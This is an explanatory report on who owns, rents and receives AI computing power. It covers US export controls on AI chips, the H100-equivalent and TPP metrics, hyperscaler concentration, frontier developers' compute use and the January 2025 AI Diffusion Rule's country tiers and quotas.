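# Who gets AI computing power: the spread of AI data centres to US allies and partners, and the concentration of cloud access in a few companies

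## How AI computing power is sold, rented and counted

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. They install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast network links. US companies design most of the chips, and a handful of firms, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, own a large part of the world's stock. Everyone else who wants advanced AI has to buy chips, usually in transactions that involve US law, or rent time on another company's chips. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit China's access to the most powerful chips. That policy also raised the harder question of which other countries may have the chips, how many, and on whose conditions.

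### From designer to user

Analysts use the H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022, as their standard unit of compute. Nvidia designed the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it on a process called 4N, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification sheet for users of a German university's computing cluster. Customers can be refused chips even at this stage. When orders exceed what the factories can produce, Nvidia chooses whom to serve first, and supplying one customer can leave another without chips. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Washington think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) points out that successive generations of Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

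Chip manufacturers may also have to refuse orders. A factory cannot always tell from a design how powerful the finished product will be, and a customer can lie about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Factories, and the packaging firms that mount the processor beside its fast memory, must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. They can drop the presumption if a designer with BIS's approval or authorisation vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packaging firm attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

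Server makers then typically put four or eight H100s into one machine. The machine goes to its owner, and the exporter needs permission from BIS for some destinations and buyers. In the host country, data centre developers must obtain building and water permits, as well as air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators. They also need a grid operator willing to connect them.

One company may own a data centre's building, another its chips, and a third may use the chips. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, the research group Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chips' owner and OpenAI as their user. Even hyperscalers, the few largest data-centre owners, sometimes rent chips. At Sines in Portugal, Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of chips owned by a smaller firm, Nscale. A chip owner that rents out its machines is a cloud provider, which chooses its customers and sets the terms on which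 it may drop them. A company such as OpenAI then decides who may use its models. A ministry that subscribes to a chatbot may therefore depend on the consent of half a dozen firms and two governments, although it has signed a contract with only one of them.

### Buying and renting

A buyer owns the chips and has to find a building and electricity for them. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and the rest to land, construction and utilities. A renter pays by the hour, or signs a multi-year contract for a whole campus, and uses the chips over a network. Renting takes far less money up front, but the renter has no chips to fall back on if the provider stops service.

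For a long time the law treated renting chips very differently from selling them. Export rules developed around things that cross borders, and a rented chip stays where it is. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Export controls therefore did not stop a Chinese company from using chips in a Malaysian data centre, even if shipping the same chips to it in China required a licence. In November 2026 BIS narrowed that position by requiring a licence for large volumes of computing power, starting at roughly the equivalent of 760 H100s.

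### Training a model and running it

In training, thousands of chips process a large body of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means using those numbers to answer requests. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to have them close together on fast links, whereas any data centre with a copy of the model can answer a request. The same H100 chip can do either job, so a customs officer looking at a crate of them cannot tell which job the buyer has in mind.

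Training is limited mostly by how fast the chip does arithmetic, while running a model is often limited by how fast the chip can fetch the model's numbers from memory. Developers also tend to use less precise numbers for running models. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers (eight binary digits each), while a 4-bit format is more likely for running a model.

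Chips can differ more in use than their specifications suggest. Nvidia, citing April 2026 benchmarks by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that running the open model GPT-OSS-120B costs about $0.09 per million tokens (word fragments) on an H100 and about $0.02 on the newer B200. The two tests used different software, so the hardware probably accounts for only part of the gap.

### Three ways to count

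US export rules count compute in total processing performance, or TPP. The corrected text of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The total covers all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the basic step of AI arithmetic: multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts that step as two operations. Including the bit length makes it possible to compare chips that do many low-precision calculations with chips that do fewer high-precision ones.

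Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the H100. This figure assumes sparsity, meaning data with so many zeros that the chip can skip half of the work. BIS counts performance on dense data, without that shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979. Nvidia already counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, so the factor of 2 in the TPP formula is already included. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit specification gives the same result, since half of the advertised 1,979 is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. When the formats give different results, BIS uses the highest.

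A data-centre chip falls into the most strictly controlled class if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with as little as 1,600 TPP also falls into the class if its performance density, TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a designer could divide one large processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and let the customer combine them.

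To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a site's peak 8-bit performance, without sparsity, by that of one H100, so one H100e equals 15,832 TPP. A newer chip may count as several H100e. The Abilene site added 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips in the spring of 2026, which raised its total by roughly 255,000 H100e, or about two and a half per chip.

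Epoch AI acknowledges that the H100e unit leaves out memory, bandwidth and software, and so measures a chip's usefulness for training models better than for running them. Nvidia's H200, which IFP calls "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 chip", has the same processing performance as the H100. It therefore counts as exactly one H100e, although its extra memory makes it better for running large models.

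Utilities and planners measure data centres in megawatts, as do many announcements of new sites. IT power covers the servers, storage and network, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI assumes that, at peak, facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for others, unless it has better information. An H100 chip alone draws up to 700 watts. At Abilene, where the chips are newer, all the IT equipment together needs only about 809 watts per H100e. Each generation of chips delivers more compute per megawatt, so an agreement stated in gigawatts leaves the amount of compute open until the chips are specified.

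Abilene can be measured in all three units. For March 2026, Epoch AI gives a peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Dividing by a trillion and multiplying by 8 gives about 4.03 billion TPP, and dividing that by 15,832 gives 254,674 H100e. The site's IT power was 206 megawatts. By November the site had quadrupled.

| Stargate Abilene | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 254,674 | 1,018,696 |
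| TPP | 4.03 billion | 16.1 billion |
| IT power | 206 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power | 288 MW | about 1,150 MW (same ratio) |
| Capital cost | $7.8 billion | $31.2 billion |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The figures in the table are less precise than they look. Epoch AI works largely from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Abilene, that means a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. Epoch AI usually infers the number of chips from the power estimate, so any error carries over to the H100e figure, which cannot be used as a check. All of these numbers measure capacity, not how heavily the chips are used.

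### How far US law reaches

BIS's rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips that have never been in the United States. A chip made abroad is covered if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. BIS considers US technology, software and tools necessary for advanced chipmaking, so the rule covers an H100 shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a buyer in the Gulf.

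An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular place, buyer or use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the policies it uses to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect refusal, while case-by-case review has no presumed outcome. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies to chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as the H200. As conditions, a US laboratory has to test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to US customers.

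A licence exception lets a seller export without applying for a licence. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), for example, let a seller send one final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS introduced it in January 2025 with a worldwide licensing scheme, which it formally withdrew in November 2026.

US export rules treat countries differently depending on which list they are on. Country Group A:5 contains close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which get the most generous exceptions. Country Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it the same way as D:5 countries. Taiwan, where many of the chips come from, is not in A:5, so it gets favourable treatment only under rules that name it.

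An address is easy to change, so BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. Under its "ultimate parent" test, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese even if its servers never leave Singapore. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that lawfully sold chips are passed on to someone who is not allowed to have them. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A US cloud provider can therefore equip its data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

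BIS designed most of these controls with China in mind. In October 2022 it began to require a licence for sending China chips above a performance threshold, and restricted equipment for making such chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed under one of the limits, the speed at which chips exchange data. In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with TPP and density, and extended the licence requirement to more country groups that include the Gulf states and Central Asia. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), claimed jurisdiction over more goods made outside the United States. Meanwhile, BIS saw Chinese buyers getting around the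 controls through shell companies, foreign subsidiaries and data centres in other countries, which gave it reason to care about sales to nearly every country.

### From "AI" to "SI"

US government documents since the autumn of 2026 use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". President Trump signed an order to make this change on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week earlier he had complained at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order leaves existing regulations and contracts as they stand and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

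Until a new definition takes effect, "SI" has the meaning US law already gave to artificial intelligence, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in BIS's rule of November 2026 are AI chips. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order does not require this. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a program that suggests films.

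## Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate counts chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, converted into H100 equivalents (H100e). It stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not settled its numbers for early 2026 at the time.

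The company figures give the same percentage. Google has around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

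5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 2.25 + 1 = 14.25 million H100e

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of roughly 20 million, and 14.25 million is 71% of that.

A newsletter summary by Epoch AI gives a lower share, "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. A bookkeeping error probably explains the difference. Epoch AI had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not properly subtracted them from its category for other owners. Epoch AI (2026) corrected this on 15 April 2026, which cut the total by about 1 million H100e. With that million added back to the total, the five companies have 14.25 million of 21 million H100e, or 68%. The launch announcement of 6 April conflicts with this explanation, because it already has "over 70%". But Network World still wrote "more than 60%" on 10 April, so Epoch AI may have edited the announcement after the correction.

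### How the estimate is built

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI starts by estimating how many chips Nvidia has sold. It divides Nvidia's data-centre revenue among chip models, using their prices and Nvidia's remarks to investors. That revenue was $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $115.3 billion in the next.

Nvidia does not publish its chip sales by customer, but it tells investors that large cloud companies bring in around half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company buys. Epoch AI uses their figures to estimate that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. For Oracle, there is only a single Omdia estimate, for 2024.

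Epoch AI compares these shares with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Meta's capital spending reached $72 billion in 2025, presumably because of AI. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's sales, the proportion of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen that year. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%. It calls this stage, in which it adjusts other people's estimates until they agree with Nvidia's totals, "an exercise in reconciliation".

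Large buyers also pay less. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers get servers 5 to 10% cheaper than smaller clouds do, so the same money buys them more chips. If *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* their discount, then for each dollar they get

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average buyer. With *h* at about one half and *d* between 0.05 and 0.10, the factor comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

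Most of Google's computing power comes from its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), rather than from Nvidia's. Until the end of 2025, Google rented TPUs out but did not sell them, so Epoch AI credits all of them to Google. They amount to about 3.7 million H100e, or three quarters of Google's fleet. Epoch AI likewise credits all Trainium chips to Amazon, which designs them. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer.

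These inputs allow a rough check on the company figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has Google at 4.98 million H100e and Meta at 2.31 million, close to the numbers above. It also has Nvidia selling over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Microsoft's 21% of that, with the discount, is about 2.9 million, and AMD chips add perhaps 0.3 million. Amazon's 8 or 9% is about 1.2 million, to which the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that it had deployed by early 2026 add 0.9 million. Both sums fall 0.3 to 0.4 million short of the published figures. That is tolerable, since "over 13 million" is a minimum and Amazon owns older chips as well. Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025 alone, so a total of 1 million is plausible. (Network World also has Amazon running about half on AMD chips, which must be a slip for Nvidia. Epoch AI knows of no large AMD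 purchases by Amazon.)

Epoch AI estimates its uncertainty by running its model many times with inputs drawn from ranges. For Google, 90% of the results fall between 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e, and for Meta between 1.87 and 2.84 million. The five companies' estimated 71% share of all AI compute changes little across Google's range, from 70% at the low end to 72% at the high end, because the world total rises with Google's. The share depends much more on Nvidia's statements about its customers. In Epoch AI's model, the five own around 60% of all Nvidia compute. If they owned 50%, their share of all AI compute would fall to about 65%.

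Epoch AI treats the company that appears to control the chips as their owner, even where outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold the chips as collateral. It does not treat a company as the owner of chips it rents from others.

### Chips sold and chips running

The figure of 20 million H100e covers chips that designers had sold by the end of 2025, many of which were not yet running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the servers then have to reach a data centre with power for them. CoreWeave, a US cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By the end of that year it was installing some chips within weeks.

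The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, growing by almost a third each quarter, so even a short delay between the sale of chips and their use matters. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale, and about 12 million if they start after two quarters. Its central estimate for Google is that 69% of the chips the company owned were running.

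According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a later Epoch AI analysis, total peak compute, in H100e, grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the capacity to run models as agents grew 4.6 times. The second measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each one has a long text already in memory, so it depends on memory and fast links as well as arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, made up 73% of the total by that measure and 50% by peak compute, according to the Russian-language summary *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Google's TPU v7 made up about 14%. A ranking of owners by this measure would probably favour Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rely mainly on Nvidia. However, when Epoch AI tested the measure with the model Kimi K3, Blackwell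 machines reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

There are signs that the five companies' share has stopped rising. Nvidia said that hyperscalers, including Meta, accounted for slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and that other customers had led the growth. Earlier in 2025, the cloud companies had accounted for about 50% without Meta.

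### An index of concentration, and its limits

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so the index distinguishes a market dominated by one company from a market split equally among five. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

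| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.75% | 8 |
| Sum | 15.65 | 78.3% | 1,265 |

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. The remaining 22% of the world's compute belongs to owners whose individual shares Epoch AI has not estimated. If none of them is larger than CoreWeave, they add at most 93 points (4.3 × 21.7), so the index for ownership lies between about 1,270 and 1,360. By the antitrust agencies' yardstick that is well short of highly concentrated.

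The number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it rents out. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so none of its 2.25 million H100e were for rent. Google's finance chief has said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud division, but that half also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. On Epoch AI's central estimates, about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running, half of them for the cloud division, and about 65% of that half, or around 1.1 million H100e, served something other than Gemini. Microsoft rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again, so it sells more computing power than it owns.

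A rough calculation of concentration in the rental market leaves out Meta, xAI and all Chinese owners, counts half of Google's chips, and assumes that Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out all of theirs. If many small providers rent out all the other chips in the world, the concentration index is about 1,410. If none of those chips are for rent, it is about 2,470. Neither assumption is realistic, but the threshold of 1,800 lies between the two results, so ownership data are not enough to determine which side of it the rental market is on. They also don't show how much capacity is still free. Long contracts have already committed many of the chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting chips had risen by about 30% that year. What providers can do with their market position depends on contracts and on how easily customers can switch.

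### Who uses the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI compute, own almost none of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Its figures include compute used for research, training and answering users' requests.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Source of the compute |
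|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | its parent, Meta, and perhaps some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own data centres |

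Among companies that rent their computing power, OpenAI has the firmest estimate because it has disclosed the electrical capacity it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that capacity into chips, and gets nearly the same answer (1.64 million H100e) from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. The figure for Anthropic rests largely on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest a smaller fleet, although its chips may have been cheaper or have arrived late in the year. For Google and Meta, it is hard to determine how much of the parent company's fleet goes to the AI laboratory, because both companies also use a great many chips to choose advertisements and posts.

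The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running. Epoch AI suggests that the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller model developers, open models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. If chips take two quarters to come into use, the five developers' share rises to about half, but the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which already allow for a delay, would then have to come down as well. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Including these chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's figure.

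The frontier developers' share is probably rising. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third annually, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five. Nobody can sustain such growth for long, but it has begun. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

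Both companies have also added suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google, with a target of 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online within the year, and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, compared with a total cloud bill of $6.8 billion in 2025. These contracts reduce each developer's dependence on any one company, but Amazon, Google and CoreWeave now supply both. Google and SpaceX also develop models that compete with Anthropic's.

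Anthropic may become a significant owner too. According to Epoch AI, it ordered $21 billion worth of TPU v7 chips from Broadcom, which designs them with Google. Broadcom has spoken of 1 gigawatt of these chips for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 600,000 chips. One TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so the order comes to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025.

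Most other newcomers are "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave is by far the largest. It had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023, 250,000 a year later and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 497,000 in operation at the end of 2025. It plans to double its power capacity in 2026, from 850 megawatts to about 1,700. There are dozens of others, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia invests in some neoclouds, partly to avoid depending on a few powerful customers.

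Neoclouds broaden ownership of chips more than access to them. In the first quarter of 2026, one customer accounted for 45% of CoreWeave's revenue and another for 20%, and Epoch AI thinks these were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, the fourth-largest owner of chips, has signed contracts worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave and $3 billion with Nebius. A smaller company that hopes to rent from a neocloud instead of a hyperscaler may find that a hyperscaler has already rented the chips.

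### Where the chips are

In late October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of AI compute by country. It is based on customs records, which can be used to track the chips because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and exported from there. The United States received 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, according to the Taiwanese press report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The US share has been rising. It was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72% in 2025, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same estimate, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026).

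China received 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, so the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The reasons are export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models. China's share of the very large sites is even smaller. In July 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 60 such sites worldwide, running or under construction, and only three of the top 60 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). But these sites account for only about 27% of deployed compute, so the count misses most of the world's smaller data centres.

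The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Yapay zekâ gücünün yüzde 75’i ABD’nin elinde Avrupa yüzde 5’in altında*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. In 2025 a University of Oxford team led by Vili Lehdonvirta found AI data centres in only about 30 countries and none in more than 150. The team looked at what large cloud companies offered to the public, so it may have missed private or state-run sites.

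The same Turkish article places three quarters of the world's AI compute "in" the United States in one sentence and under US "control" in another, but location and control are different measures. Customs records show where chips went, whoever owned them. Epoch AI's ownership data show which companies have chips, but Epoch AI does not try to locate them. US hyperscalers commonly build abroad, and a campus such as Stargate UAE counts towards the Emirates' total by location, whoever owns or rents the chips.

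Comparing the two datasets gives a rough minimum for US-owned compute abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. About two thirds of the world's compute dated from 2025, when the US received 72% of new compute, and the rest from years when it received about 62%, so roughly 69% was in the United States. The difference implies that at least 9% of the world's compute, some 1.8 million H100e, was US-owned but located abroad. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that about 75% was in the United States would reduce the minimum to 3%. The true amount is higher in either case, because foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States.

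The two datasets seem to disagree about China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while 10% went to China when counted by location. Smuggling could explain much of the gap, because the ownership figure covers only official purchases. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US controls. Adding them raises the Chinese share to between 7 and 13%.

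Neither dataset covers the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is an Oracle cloud customer, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centres outside China. The chips in those data centres count as Oracle's by ownership and as the host country's by location, even when a Chinese company is using them.

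## Dividing the world into tiers: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued export rules for AI chips that covered every country in the world. Their official title is *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but most people call them the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

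Since October 2023, buyers in the Gulf had needed a licence for advanced chips. To get the chips, the Emirati company G42 negotiated for months, then sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*). The Biden administration was pleased with the result but thought the process too slow to repeat for every country and every deal, so it set standard terms in the Diffusion Rule.

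It also wanted to influence where companies build the most powerful systems. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries, while American AI spread elsewhere. BIS said it worried that better models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and help governments and criminals carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

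### Three groups of countries

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required sellers to get a licence to send advanced data-centre chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies in these places could buy as many chips as they liked if their ultimate parent was also based in one of them or in the United States. They had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to file the certificate with BIS for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

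BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and also applied it to companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.

All remaining countries, which commentators called tier two, got a quota. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 exempt partners. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were not exempt, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states.

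### What buyers in a quota country could get

Under the small-order exception, a buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without using up any of its country's quota. BIS counted all chips going to the same ultimate parent, from all sellers, towards one allowance, so a company could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

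Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licences for a country added up to 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. This quota was the same for Iceland as for India. It covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it.

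A government could double its quota by giving the United States assurances about export controls, clean energy and technology security. BIS listed no such countries when it published the rule. Sellers also had to submit a purchase order with each application, and licences would generally run for one year instead of the usual four, presumably to stop buyers from reserving quota they did not need.

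### Approved operators

The quota applied only to companies without special approval from BIS. A company that met a set of security conditions could become a "validated end user", which let it build data centres without a licence for each shipment and without using up the host country's quota.

A company from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for approval in one country at a time. Each approval would give it a separate allowance in that country, rising from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. By then, one approved company could own more than six times as many chips as all unapproved buyers in that country were allowed combined.

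Companies from the United States or the 18 exempt partners could apply for a single approval that covered all but the embargoed countries. Their allowance was a share of all the advanced chips that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned, measured in TPP:

- at most 25% outside the United States and the exempt partners
- at most 7% in any single country outside that circle
- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States

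To get these privileges, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to vet their staff, report their chips site by site twice a year, and show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Those applying for a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had not left, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

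### From a quota to a number of chips

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a country's quota comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

An approved US operator could go well beyond that quota. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft owned about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Microsoft could have placed 7% of that, or 245,000 H100e, in a single quota country such as Malaysia, which is almost five times the quota. It could have had 875,000 H100e across all the quota countries together. These figures include chips Microsoft already had there, so it could have added somewhat fewer.

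| Owner of the chips | Limit in one quota country (H100e) | Compared with the basic quota |
|---|---|---|
| All unapproved buyers together | 49,900 | 1 |
| The same, with a government agreement | 99,800 | 2 |
| One company approved for that country, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 2 |
| The same company, 2027 | 320,000 | 6.4 |
| Oracle (7% of 1 million) | 70,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon (7% of 2.5 million) | 175,000 | 3.5 |
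| Microsoft (7% of 3.5 million) | 245,000 | 4.9 |
| Google (7% of 5 million) | 350,000 | 7 |

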